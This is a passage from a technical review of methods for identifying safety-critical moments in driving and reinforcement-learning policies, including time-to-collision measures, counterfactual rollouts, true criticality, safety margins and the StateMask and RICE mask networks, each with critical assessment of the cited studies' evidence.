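Dividing this by the hardest braking available gives the brake threat number. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the crash. A related measure, time to brake, is the time left before full braking can no longer prevent the crash.

The table applies these measures to a car driving at 30 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s². The RSS distances use the same values as the worked example.

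| Situation | TTC | RSS distance | Braking needed now | Can braking prevent a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m behind a leader at 30 m/s | none | 103 m | 0 | no crash predicted |
| 10 m behind a leader at 30 m/s | none | 103 m | 0 | no crash predicted |
| 30 m behind a leader at 20 m/s | 3 s | 134 m | 1.7 m/s² | yes, for another 2.4 s |
| 5 m behind a leader at 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 134 m | 10 m/s² | no |

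RSS marks every situation except the first as dangerous. TTC ranks the 5 m gap as the most urgent, although braking can no longer prevent that crash. With the 30 m gap, the car has 2.4 seconds before it must brake fully, and the choice of whether to brake becomes decisive as that time runs out. A search for safety-critical states should therefore target brake threat numbers just below 1, rather than the highest ones.

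Steering needs a separate calculation. Westhofen and colleagues' *time to react* is the latest moment at which a manoeuvre such as braking, steering or accelerating would still work. This comes close to measuring whether the choice of action matters. But it still depends on a prediction of the other vehicle's movement, which can be wrong. For the 10 m gap in the table, the required braking is zero because the calculation assumes the leader won't brake.

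### How far the measures agree

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures on objects that a car's perception software had missed or falsely detected. The established measures mostly agreed, with correlations above 0.69, but this is weak evidence that the measures are accurate, because most of them are calculated from the same gap and closing speed. Many missed objects that would have required hard braking had a time to collision (TTC) above 3 seconds.

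One of their examples shows the opposite problem, a false alarm. The software missed a real vehicle ahead for about 16 seconds. The braking needed peaked at 2.4 m/s² and fell to zero as both vehicles stopped. A cautious version of TTC, which allows for any acceleration or braking within set limits, stayed at around 1 to 2 seconds even after they had stopped.

It is hard to say which measure is right without an independent standard. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that there is no standard way to label criticality. In its tests on a simulated accident dataset, two measures marked nearly 100% of cases as critical, so the study rejected them as unreliable. It then built one set of labels from other measures, which it assumed were correct. Those labels can't reveal an error that the measures share. *Comparison-Based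 Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) objects more broadly that measures like TTC rely on fixed assumptions about motion rather than calibration against observed crashes.

### Human labels in a search for failures

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, used human judgement to find crashes of a DQN policy in highway-env. They objected that value-gap scores can be high in safe, steady traffic with vehicles on both sides and low just before an unavoidable crash, as in the earlier example of three highway moments. This objection applies only if the scores are meant to find danger.

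Du and Driggs-Campbell had that aim because they were using adaptive stress testing, in which a search algorithm controls the surroundings and looks for ways to make the tested policy fail. Their algorithm chose the actions of the eight vehicles nearest to the car. The search works better if it also receives rewards for getting closer to a crash, so they trained a classifier to supply them.

People first labelled individual states from simulated drives as dangerous or not. Each state consisted of the car's action, the actions of the eight neighbours, and the car's own observation. Du and Driggs-Campbell balanced the two labels and trained a Bayesian neural network on them. Such a network gives a range of answers when it processes the same state several times. The mean $\mu$ of these answers estimates how likely the state is to be dangerous, and the variance $\sigma^2$ shows how uncertain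 the network is. Before a crash, the search received the reward

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is a simple measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The search thus relied on the human labels where the classifier was confident, and more on distance elsewhere.

They then measured the share of time steps before each crash that broke the RSS rules. In one of two starting set-ups, the median share rose from 21% with distance alone to 32% with the classifier. The shares also shifted upwards in the other set-up. Using the value gap as the reward instead raised the share only slightly compared with distance alone.

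Using the classifier therefore led to crashes preceded by more dangerous driving. The comparison doesn't show that the classifier found more crashes. It also doesn't show that the policy was to blame for them, since the search also controlled the neighbours. The labels didn't record whether another action would have helped, so the classifier couldn't distinguish a mistake from a situation where no action would have helped. The title mentions domain experts, but the paper doesn't report how many people labelled the states or how often they agreed.

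### How far people agree

Betschinske and Peters measured agreement by asking three people to judge, from top-down replays, whether activations of their simulated emergency brake were necessary. Agreement was moderate, and all three gave the same rating in over two-thirds of cases. Betschinske and Peters suggest that people might differ partly because "necessary" has several meanings. Braking may count as necessary because a driver would expect it, because the risk was high, or because a crash would otherwise have followed.

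Agreement between raters also depends on how much interpretation a question requires. *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) measured agreement between two raters of driving scenes with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.927 for whether there was a stop sign, 0.688 for traffic density, and only 0.325 for visibility at the intersection. Judging whether a moment is critical takes at least as much interpretation as judging visibility, so raters could well disagree about it to a similar extent.

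Larger driving datasets now include such judgements. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations from Waymo's driving logs, each 20 seconds long. Raters picked the earliest frame in which the critical event was visible, but were also told to choose a frame where the car had already started to respond. A model then generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. The raters chose three from a small selection of these and scored them from 0 to 10.

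These scores resemble action values, but they come from people instead of the policy. If one path scores 10 and the others score 3, the choice matters a great deal. However, the instructions called for one good path and two that might be worse, so they account for some of the spread. The scale also doesn't measure harm, since a path loses two points for a safety violation, the same as for a late reaction. A path with a near miss and no other fault could score 8, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path. They don't report how often raters agreed on the frame or the scores.

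*nuReasoning* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which one expert corrects automatically generated labels, including risk levels, and a second expert audits them. But the second expert sees the first one's work, and the team removes cases that remain ambiguous. The paper makes clear that its published agreement figures therefore don't measure how often two people judging independently would agree.

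### Where these scores and the policy's values differ

Physical measures can use the positions of all vehicles, including those missing from the policy's observation. In highway-env, for example, a car approaching fast from behind has a short TTC even though the default observation omits that car. People can recognise hazards that are hard to express as a gap and a speed. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, for which TTC is difficult to measure. A human judge would also object to running a red light on an empty street, but TTC and PET would miss this because they need a second road user.

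Human judgement can also correct rules that are too rigid. *DriveCritic* (2025) collects cases where a rule-based driving score and human preferences often diverge, such as when a driver makes slow progress for a good reason. It selected these cases for their difficulty, so they don't show how often the rules fail in ordinary driving.

Another advantage of the policy's values is that they can reflect consequences beyond the few seconds that most physical predictions cover, such as entering a lane from which the car will later have to force its way out. They also depend on how this particular policy drives. In the table, the car 30 m behind a slower leader has 2.4 seconds to brake, and its brake threat number is the same whichever policy is driving. But the policy's choice in the next second hardly matters if it reliably brakes in time, and may decide whether the car crashes if it tends to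 brake too late.

An engineer can learn the most from moments where the scores disagree. If the brake threat number is 0.8 but the policy's values for different actions are nearly equal, braking could still prevent the crash, but the policy's estimates show little benefit from it. Either the estimates are wrong, or the policy would start to brake and then crash anyway. To find out which, the engineer has to make the car brake at that moment and let the drive continue.

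## Replaying a moment with different actions

In a simulator, an engineer can return to a chosen moment, make the car do something else, and watch the rest of the drive unfold. Researchers call this a counterfactual rollout. It has four steps:

1. Drive up to the chosen moment and save the state of the simulation.
2. Restore that state and replace the car's action with another one.
3. Let a continuation policy, usually the car's own policy, drive on until the episode or a time limit ends.
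4. Compare the outcome with that of the original drive.

If five rollouts of the earlier braking-leader example, one per action, return 10, 2, 0, 1 and 2, the moment is critical, even when the network's own estimates for those actions have become nearly equal.

The saved state has to include more than positions and speeds. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that learned by self-play, meaning that copies of it drive all the vehicles. Each copy keeps an internal memory of what it has observed, so every vehicle's memory is saved along with the simulator's state. Without it, the surrounding drivers would resume with no record of the last few seconds, and might behave differently for that reason alone.

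Two rollouts can also end differently by chance, because many policies draw their actions at random from a set of probabilities. Wei and colleagues used the same random numbers in every version of a scene, so a vehicle whose situation hadn't changed made the same choice again. But a rescue could still depend on one lucky set of numbers, so they ran each promising retry once more with fresh numbers. Of these, 88% succeeded again, which suggests that some rescues found in a single rollout are likely to be false.

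### True criticality

Grushin and colleagues turned the rollout into a measurement. Their true criticality is the return that a policy can expect to lose if its next $n$ actions are random:

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

Here $R_\gamma$ is the discounted return from time $t$ on, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the same policy with $n$ consecutive random actions starting at $t$. Each random action is drawn uniformly from the available actions, including the one the policy would have chosen.

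When $n = 1$ and the policy picks the best action, this measure is Huang and colleagues' gap between the best value and the mean, but calculated from measured returns instead of the network's estimates. In the example where the car ahead brakes, the gap is 10 − 3 = 7.

An exact calculation requires much more computation as $n$ grows. With five possible actions, there are 625 sequences of four actions and 390,625 sequences of eight, so Grushin and colleagues sample sequences instead. Their algorithm runs the episode up to time $t$ and lets the policy continue normally to get the undisturbed return. It then goes back to $t$ many times, takes $n$ random actions each time, lets the policy finish, and averages the returns. The estimate is the undisturbed return minus this average.

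Each run stops after 459 steps because, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that far away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. The algorithm makes at least ten random trials and adds more until the estimated sampling error is at most 0.2 points of return.

The method needs a simulator that can restore the state at $t$ or that always responds to the same actions in the same way. If the simulator can restore the state but has some randomness, the undisturbed return also needs averaging over many runs. If it can't restore the state but is repeatable, the engineer can restart the episode and repeat every action up to $t$, which is slower. The method doesn't work with a real car on a real road because neither condition holds.

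True criticality can also mislead a search for driving mistakes, because it is negative when the policy's action is worse than the average random one. Suppose the policy mistakenly holds its speed behind the braking leader. Its return is 2, a random action would earn 3 on average, and the true criticality is −1. An empty road scores about 0, so an engineer who sorted the moments of a drive from highest to lowest would find the fatal mistake at the bottom of the list.

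Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when an agent destroys itself by its own action. Comparing against an optimal policy would solve this problem, but they note that finding one may be intractable. A more modest remedy is to examine strongly negative scores as well as positive ones, since the negative scores show where the policy did worse than chance.

### Safety margins

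These measurements are far too slow to make during a drive. Making them for two Atari games, with two agents each, took about a week on one desktop computer. Grushin and colleagues therefore fitted them to a proxy criticality, a score that can be computed immediately from the agent's network.

For an agent trained by a form of deep Q-learning, the proxy was the range of the action values. For an agent trained with A3C, a method that outputs action probabilities, it was the difference between the largest and smallest log probability. The researchers collected 1,000 moments per agent and game, one from each episode. They picked half of the moments at random and, because high proxy scores are rare, chose the other half to cover the whole range of scores. At each moment they measured the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

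From these pairs they estimated, for each proxy score and each $n$, a loss that 95% of comparable moments stay below. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this upper bound stays within a tolerance chosen by the user. Suppose that, at the current proxy score, the bounds are as follows:

| Random actions in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the loss | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 9 |

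The margin is 2 with a tolerance of 2, and 3 with a tolerance of 5. In a car that makes one decision per second, a margin of 2 would be two seconds of random driving.

The definition also requires every shorter sequence to stay within the tolerance, so if the bounds were 0.5, 3 and 1.5, the margin would be 1. In practice, a longer sequence can do less harm than a shorter one. In the game Pong, one agent sometimes lost a second point after the random actions had ended, and in some cases that second loss was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

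On moments held back for testing, between 93% and 100% of the measured losses stayed below the bound, against a target of 95%. The bounds were therefore fairly accurate even though the proxy predicted individual losses poorly. When a proxy often scores critical moments low, the method produces smaller margins, which is safe but makes harmless moments look risky.

However, the margin limits only the *average* loss over random actions. If one of five actions loses 10 points and the other four lose nothing, the average loss is 2, which is within a tolerance of 2. A driver who took a margin of 1 to mean that any single action is fine could pick the one that loses 10 points.

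### Warnings before a loss

Grushin and colleagues then checked whether margins were small just before an agent lost. They used Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player shoots at approaching enemies, and looked at 100 episodes. For the A3C agent, the lowest 5% of margins contained 47% of the losses. (Strictly, they counted how often the proxy score was in its top 5%, and the margins follow from that score.)

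The lowest 5% of margins contained 47% of the losses, about nine times the share expected if margins and losses were unrelated. The other 53% of losses occurred at higher margins. For the agent trained by deep Q-learning, the lowest 5% contained only 22% of the losses. These results come from Beamrider, a video game that doesn't involve driving.

The 47% figure also applies to the moment one step before the agent is destroyed, when a human supervisor may have no time left to help. The average margins at a tolerance of 1 show how much earlier a warning might come.

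| Time | A3C agent | Deep Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step before destruction | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 steps before | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 steps before | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Average over all episodes | 9.2 | 4.7 |

Four steps before the end, the A3C agent's margin was already well below its average, while the other agent's was almost normal. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of the A3C agent's losses. Nobody supervised the agent in the experiment, so this is an upper estimate that assumes the supervisor reacts instantly and always knows the right action.

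### Replaying every step of a run

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) used rollouts to explain whole runs. At every state in a run, they forced the agent to take a different action from the original, then let its policy continue. If every such deviation makes the result worse, the original run is a good answer to the question "why this path and not another?"

To choose which run to explain, they scored each state by multiplying the range of its action values by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, then averaged the scores over the run. They tested this on two standard control tasks, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. From the runs with the highest average scores, they picked the one with the best result. Every deviation from that run lowered the reward in the landing task and lengthened the run in the arm task. When they picked a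 run using the value range alone, some deviations improved the result.

This is good evidence that their score finds successful runs, but weak evidence that it finds critical moments. Clifford and colleagues leave the search for single critical states to future work. Their goal term could even be harmful for driving, because it uses the agent's expected return as a sign of closeness to the goal. A car about to crash has a low expected return, so the term would lower the score of many of the states a safety engineer is looking for.

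### The last avoidable moment

After a crash, an engineer can work backwards through the drive, trying different actions at each step until one prevents the crash. *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this search to build a memory for a driving agent in highway-env. The agent, OpenAI's large language model GPT-6 Astra, picks one of the five usual actions at each step.

They test every available action at a saved state. The car takes the action for one decision interval, and then a continuation policy drives, for four seconds in total. There are two continuation policies. One follows the vehicle in front according to a standard formula, and the other always picks whatever lowers its estimated risk most. Guo and colleagues also vary the traffic. In one condition it stays as it was, and in three others they scale the motion of the surrounding vehicles up or down. Each action therefore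 gets eight rollouts, and a state with five actions gets 40. The results sort the actions into three classes:

- **Recoverable:** in all four traffic conditions, at least one continuation policy avoids a collision.
- **Uncertain:** in exactly one condition, both continuation policies collide.
- **Dangerous:** in two or more conditions, both collide.

After a crash, Guo and colleagues find the latest saved step that still had a recoverable action. They store it only if another action at that step was dangerous, because otherwise the choice of action didn't decide the outcome. One stored event fits the definition of a safety-critical state almost perfectly. Moving right avoided a collision in all four conditions, while the other four actions led to a collision in every rollout.

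The driver may have gone wrong before the last moment when the crash could be avoided. In the earlier example, the car is 30 m behind a slower leader, closing at 10 m/s and able to brake at 8 m/s². If it chooses an action once a second and never brakes, it crashes after three seconds.

| Time | Gap | Braking needed | If the car waits one more second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 1.7 m/s² | it can still stop closing in time |
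| 1 s | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² | it can still stop closing in time |
| 2 s | 10 m | 5 m/s² | it crashes |

The search picks the decision at 2 seconds because that is when waiting becomes fatal, but a good driver would have braked gently at the start. Training the policy only on that step might produce a car that always brakes hard at the last moment.

While driving, the agent first chooses an action based only on recent traffic. If a surrounding vehicle poses enough risk, a program looks for a similar stored event. If the rollouts for that event favoured an action other than the agent's choice, the language model receives the stored results and decides again.

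### How much the replays helped

Guo and colleagues compared their agent with three others that also store past experience. The strongest was RESPOND, which matches the pattern of risks around the car. They counted an episode as a success if the car completed 30 decisions without a collision. The last column gives the standard error of the difference, calculated for 90 independent episodes per setting.

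| Setting | XMind | RESPOND | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2.5 | 93.3% | 86.7% | 6.6 points | 4.4 |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 6.7 points | 5.0 |
| 5 lanes, density 3.0 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 6.6 points | 5.9 |

The mean gain is 6.6 points. In any single setting, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The three settings together give a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 12.5 points, so the gain is probably real but could be very small.

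Even that may overstate the evidence. The 90 episodes came from three rounds of 30, and all twelve success rates in the full comparison are whole multiples of one thirtieth, which would be very unlikely if the 90 episodes were independent. If the rounds largely repeated each other, the standard errors are up to 1.7 times as large and the interval includes zero.

Guo and colleagues also ran a version without rollouts, which is a better test of the rollouts themselves. In this version, the language model reviewed each recorded episode and suggested a better action without testing it. The success rate in the hardest setting fell from 83.3% to 78.9%, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 6 points. Removing all stored events lowered the rate to 66.7%, a much clearer drop. The memory seems to help, but the benefit of testing its advice in simulation is unproven.

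The agent's successful drives weren't always more cautious, either. In both five-lane settings, their average minimum time to collision was shorter than RESPOND's.

Guo and colleagues also tested the agent on recorded events from real roads, such as sudden braking and cut-ins. Adding the memory of stored events lowered the peak risk by a further 1.7 to 2 percentage points on two datasets and slightly raised it on the third. They evaluated the agent's decisions with the same kind of rollout they had used to build the memory, so any error in the rollouts could have made its advice look better than it was.

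### Which action to substitute

The table gives the return lost by replacing the best action in two of the invented highway states from the section on value scores. It shows how much the loss depends on the substitute action.

| State | Random action | Second-best action | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes hard | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Steady following | 6.2 | 1 | 10 |

Only the second-best action column separates the two states clearly, because steady following has two good actions. A trained policy doesn't make mistakes at random, so this column is probably the best guide to the mistakes it is likely to make.

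*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses the second-best action in highway-env for a similar reason. But the ranking of actions comes from the policy's own estimates, which are least reliable for actions it rarely takes. Grushin and colleagues rejected the worst action on these grounds. The action that the policy rates worst may be harmless, and the rollout would then miss a critical state. Random actions don't depend on the estimates, so they are a better check on a value-based score, although many of them are mistakes that no trained car would make.

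When a policy has only five actions, an engineer can test each one separately, as Guo and colleagues do, and keep all the results. If the car has continuous steering and braking, the engineer has to select which actions to test, and should include small delays and weak braking as well as violent swerves.

### How long to interfere, and from when

Changing a single action may have very little effect. Amitai and colleagues made an agent take its second-best action once, then let it drive and followed it over seven steps. When they chose states by the gap between action values, the agent usually returned to its original path at once, so the altered drive looked almost identical to the original. They suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions instead.

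Their result is also a reason for caution about value gaps, because a large gap doesn't guarantee that one wrong action has lasting consequences. The effect of an action also depends on how long it lasts. By default, highway-env's cars decide once a second, while Wei and colleagues' cars decide every tenth of a second, so one wrong action by their cars ends before most human drivers could react.

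Grushin and colleagues alter up to 32 actions, but random sequences imitate real mistakes poorly. A tired or badly trained driver tends to repeat the same mistake, such as failing to brake, for several seconds. With five actions, three random choices in a row are all "change nothing" only once in 125 trials on average. Most random sequences mix steering left and right or speeding up and slowing down, which can partly cancel out.

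Wei and colleagues instead use a policy that takes its driving style, from cautious to aggressive, as an input. They return to an earlier moment, change the style for the rest of the attempt, and train the policy on the retries that succeed. On a benchmark of 1,000 difficult traffic scenes, the retrained policy scored 66.6 out of 100. When the retries kept the original style and differed only by chance, it scored 59.8, barely above the 58.7 it reached with ordinary extra training. Many of the failed attempts evidently needed a sustained change in behaviour to succeed.

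The same experiments suggest how far to go back. Restarting one second before the failure gave a score of 62.8, three seconds gave 65.2, and five seconds gave 64.6. The best result, 66.6, came from using the policy's value estimates to choose a different moment for each failure. Wei and colleagues restart from the latest saved state whose estimate is at least halfway between the estimate at the failure and the highest estimate in the seconds before it. If the estimate falls from 8 to 2, they restart from the last saved state with an estimate of at least 5. These scores are for the retrained policy, so they measure only indirectly whether the chosen moments were the decisive ones.

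### Who drives afterwards

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, show how strongly the continuation policy affects whether a crash is judged avoidable. They ran a rule-based planner 15,000 times in each of two simulated junction scenes, against a varied set of learned drivers. After every crash, they rewound the simulation two seconds and tried to avoid the crash. The simulation is deterministic, so the unchanged planner would have crashed again.

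They first tried up to 100 combinations of three planner parameters. If none worked, they gave control of the car to a separate policy that had learned to avoid collisions.

| Scene | Crashes | Avoided by the retuned planner | Avoided only by the separate policy | Avoided by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across the path | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

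An engineer who tried only the retuned planner would have called 51% of the crashes in the first scene and 57% in the second unavoidable. With the separate policy, those figures fall to 10% and 34%. A better driver might have avoided more of the crashes, so "unavoidable" here means only that neither the planner nor the policy avoided them.

One of their crashes matches the earlier example of a policy that brakes and then speeds up again. The planner braked behind a car that had stopped in a turn, then accelerated into it because the planner's field of attention was too narrow. In such a case, an engineer needs rollouts with the car's own policy to see how much a choice matters for the car as it is, and rollouts with a better driver to see what the car should have been able to do.

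Guo and colleagues' rule is more lenient than either. It counts an action as recoverable if at least one of two continuation policies avoids a collision, and the successful policy may differ between traffic conditions. Suppose that after a lane change, the car-following policy is safe only if traffic is slow, and the risk-minimising policy only if it is fast. The lane change counts as recoverable, although a car that had to choose one policy in advance could still crash. Also, in real use the language model drives after the action, rather than either of these policies.

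The behaviour of the other vehicles also matters. In *CRAFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning driving policies, nearby vehicles hold their current action for a short time in each simulated alternative, and the action then fades out. Comparing hundreds of options this way takes little computation, but the vehicles can't respond to what the car does. Wei and colleagues let every vehicle react, which takes more computation, and the results still depend on how realistic the simulated drivers are.

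### Lost reward or crashes caused

Grushin and colleagues measure lost return, which does not necessarily reflect harm. Wei and colleagues' results show how much a search for lost reward can differ from a search for crashes. Before the extra training, 23.1% of their policy's runs in the difficult scenes ended because time ran out, usually after the car had waited too long for a gap. Only 3.8% ended in a collision that was the car's fault, so a search for the moments that decide success would mostly find moments when the car hesitated.

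A retry that corrects hesitation by driving more aggressively may reach the destination by forcing another driver off the road. Wei and colleagues therefore reject any retry in which another vehicle crashes or leaves the road, unless the same vehicle did so at least as early in the comparison run. They rank the remaining retries by completion, then by the number of other vehicles harmed, and then by arrival time. When they ranked by reward instead, the retrained policy's score fell from 66.6 to 63.4.

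The most direct measure of a safety-critical state is the share of rollouts that end in a crash after each action, but estimating it takes far more rollouts than most of these studies use. Suppose an action causes a crash in 10% of the traffic situations that could plausibly follow. If Guo and colleagues' four conditions were a random sample of those situations, the action would pass all four tests about two times in three, and the memory would recommend it as recoverable.

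## Networks trained to mark critical states, tested by intervention

Rollouts measure how much an action matters, but they are slow. XMind, for example, needed 40 of them to sort five actions at a single saved state. A neural network could instead learn from many disturbed drives which moments matter, then mark such moments in a new drive almost instantly. But nobody has correct answers to train it on, so researchers have to derive the training signal from the return.

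### StateMask

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network, the mask network, to a trained policy. At every step the mask network receives the state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the policy's action goes ahead, and if it outputs 1, the simulator replaces that action with one drawn uniformly at random from all the others. The mask network is trained to have as many actions replaced as possible while leaving the average return unchanged. The steps where it keeps the policy's action are the important ones, and a step's importance score is the probability that the mask network outputs 0 there.

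If $\eta(\bar\pi)$ is the original policy's average return and $\eta(\pi_\theta)$ the average return with replacements, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; |\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar\pi)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[a^e] \ge c,$$

where $a^e$ is the mask network's output and $c$ is the smallest share of steps it must replace. Without this limit, the network could meet the objective perfectly by never replacing anything. In the training algorithm, a bonus for replacing actions enforces the limit.

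In the earlier example of the braking leader, the five actions are worth 10, 2, 0, 1 and 2. Replacing the best action with one of the other four gives an average return of 1.25, a loss of 8.75. On an empty road, the loss is less than 0.1. The network therefore learns to replace actions on the empty road and keep the braking. This resembles true criticality for a single random action, except that StateMask replaces many actions in the same drive, so the importance of one step depends on what happens at the others. If braking at either of two moments would prevent a crash, the network has to keep only one of them, and the other may look unimportant.

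The absolute value in the objective makes training harder, because the masked return might keep swinging back and forth if each update simply raised it when it was too low and lowered it when it was too high. Cheng and colleagues limit each update so that the gap between the masked and original returns can't grow. If the original policy earns 100 and the masked one 80, the next masked policy has to earn between 80 and 120. They prove this for an exact version of the update, but they train the network with an approximation. In ten games, which ranged from balancing a pole to StarCraft II but did not include driving, the masked return differed from the original by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most.

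StateMask needs only the policy's observations and actions, and a simulator that can replace those actions. It doesn't use value estimates, so it would also work for a policy trained by imitation if someone defines a return.

### Steps where a random action would be better

True criticality is negative when the policy wrongly holds its speed behind the braking leader. The policy's return is 2, and the other four actions would earn an average of 3.25, so replacing its action raises the return by 1.25 on average. StateMask's objective treats a rise in the return like a fall, which encourages the network to keep the policy's action at that step and mark the step as important. Marking such steps is useful to an engineer looking for mistakes.

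Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss important steps whose effects cancel out within an episode. The objective also compares averages over many episodes, so a crash avoided in one drive could hide a new crash in another.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping group, removes the absolute value and trains the mask network to maximise the masked return plus a small bonus for every replaced action. This cut training time by 16.8% on average, and the marks did about as well in tests. The simplification assumes that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy's own. A policy that makes driving mistakes violates this assumption in the very states an engineer wants to find. In the example, the new objective gives the network 1.25 points of return and a bonus for replacing the mistaken action, so the network learns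 to mark the step as unimportant. The StateMask paper had tested a similar objective, which simply maximised the masked return, and its marks were less accurate for poorly trained policies.

### Predicting the return from a recording

EDGE (2021), an earlier method from some of the same researchers, fits a statistical model to recorded episodes, without changing any actions. The model predicts the final return from the sequence of steps, and the steps with the most weight in the prediction count as important. Cheng and colleagues report that the model performs poorly on long episodes and that every new episode requires a separate model.

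A more basic problem for driving is that a state can predict the return even when the action taken there has little effect on it. A method based on prediction may well mark the moments just before an unavoidable crash, which are dangerous but not critical.

*Deep State Identifier*, a method from Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, also relies on prediction. It needs only video and the return of each episode, without any record of the actions. One network learns to predict the return from the whole video. A second network, the detector, then gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1, and its training combines three penalties:

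- **Importance:** the penalty is high if the weighted frames no longer predict the return.
- **Compactness:** the penalty grows with the total weight, so the detector marks few frames.
- **Reverse:** the penalty is high if the *unmarked* frames can still predict the return.

The reverse penalty addresses a problem that StateMask does not solve. If two moments each reveal the outcome, the detector can satisfy the importance penalty by marking only one of them, but it must mark both to satisfy the reverse penalty.

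Liu and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labelled the obvious decision points by hand, such as the frames just before the agent opens a door. They compared the marks with these labels using the F1 score, which falls when a method marks the wrong frames or misses the right ones. The score was 69% with the importance penalty alone, 76% with the reverse penalty added, and 80% with all three. People can easily agree on such labels in a grid world, but the disagreement between human raters of driving scenes suggests that agreement is much harder in traffic.

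The detector could in principle work on dashcam recordings, which rarely include the driver's exact actions. But a crash video contains many frames that reveal the outcome, including the impact itself. The reverse penalty would push the detector to mark all of them, whether or not the driver still had a choice. The method also doesn't include rerunning the agent to check the marks. It relies on the first network to predict returns from videos with missing frames, although that network was trained only on complete ones.

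### The fidelity test

EDGE also introduced a test for marks that doesn't need human labels, and Cheng and colleagues adopted it. It has four steps:

1. Rank the steps of a recorded episode by importance.
2. Find the unbroken stretch of a chosen length that contains the most top-ranked steps.
3. Replay the episode up to that stretch, force random actions until the stretch ends, and let the policy finish.
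4. Measure how much the return has changed.

Cheng and colleagues give the resulting score in *RICE* as

$$\text{fidelity} = \log\frac{d}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L},$$

where $d$ is the average change in return, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, $l$ the length of the stretch and $L$ the length of the episode. If random actions in 4 of 40 decisions cause half the largest possible change, the score is $\log 0.5 - \log 0.1 \approx 1.6$ with natural logarithms. A stretch of 16 decisions that causes 80% of the largest change scores only about 0.7. The score is zero if the damage is merely in proportion to the length of the stretch.

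StateMask had the highest fidelity in all ten games and at all four stretch lengths, from 10% to 40% of the episode. The other methods tested included EDGE and a score almost the same as Huang and colleagues' gap between the best value and the mean. In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues disturbed the agent during the 10% of steps in each episode that each method ranked highest. The table shows how far the agent's win rate fell, in percentage points.

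| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Best value minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.9 | 2.6 | 28.9 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 29.9 | 0.3 | 25.2 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |

StateMask's lead is large in Pong, but its lead over EDGE in Connect 4 and over both methods in StarCraft II is small compared with the variation between runs. The fidelity test also favours StateMask because it uses random actions, the same intervention the mask network trains on. A test with more realistic mistakes, such as braking a second late, might rank the methods differently.

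A method scores lower on this test when it marks steps that aren't critical, because random actions on an empty road barely change the return. But its score tends not to drop when it misses critical steps. Suppose a drive has two critical moments, hard braking after 10 seconds and a tight merge after 30. A method that marks only the braking can score as well as one that marks both, because the test disturbs only one short stretch, and a crash there ends the drive before the merge. An engineer who reviews only the marked moments would then miss the merge.

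To find such omissions, a tester can disturb every step except the marked ones. If the return barely falls, the marks probably include everything important. Cheng and colleagues in effect did this when they compared the masked and original returns. The average difference of 5.2% is small for a game, but it could hide a serious problem in driving. If the extra crashes were equally likely at any point in a drive, each would remove about half of a drive's return on average, so a 5.2% loss would mean roughly one extra crash in ten drives. The check is also a strong test only if the mask network replaces a large share of the actions.

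Surveying people doesn't solve this problem either. Of 41 participants, 71% preferred StateMask's highlights for a well-trained agent and 59% for a weaker one. They picked the highlights that best matched their own intuition, so the survey can't reveal critical moments that people also overlook.

### Training again from the marked states

If the marks are right, they should help a developer improve the policy. RICE restarts training from marked states, which lets the policy practise decisive moments without driving up to them each time. At the start of a training episode, it chooses at random between two options. It either starts the episode as usual, or runs the policy through a whole episode, finds the most important step with the mask network, and resets the simulator to that state. The starting states therefore follow a mixture:

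$$\mu(s) = \beta\, d(s) + (1-\beta)\,\rho(s),$$

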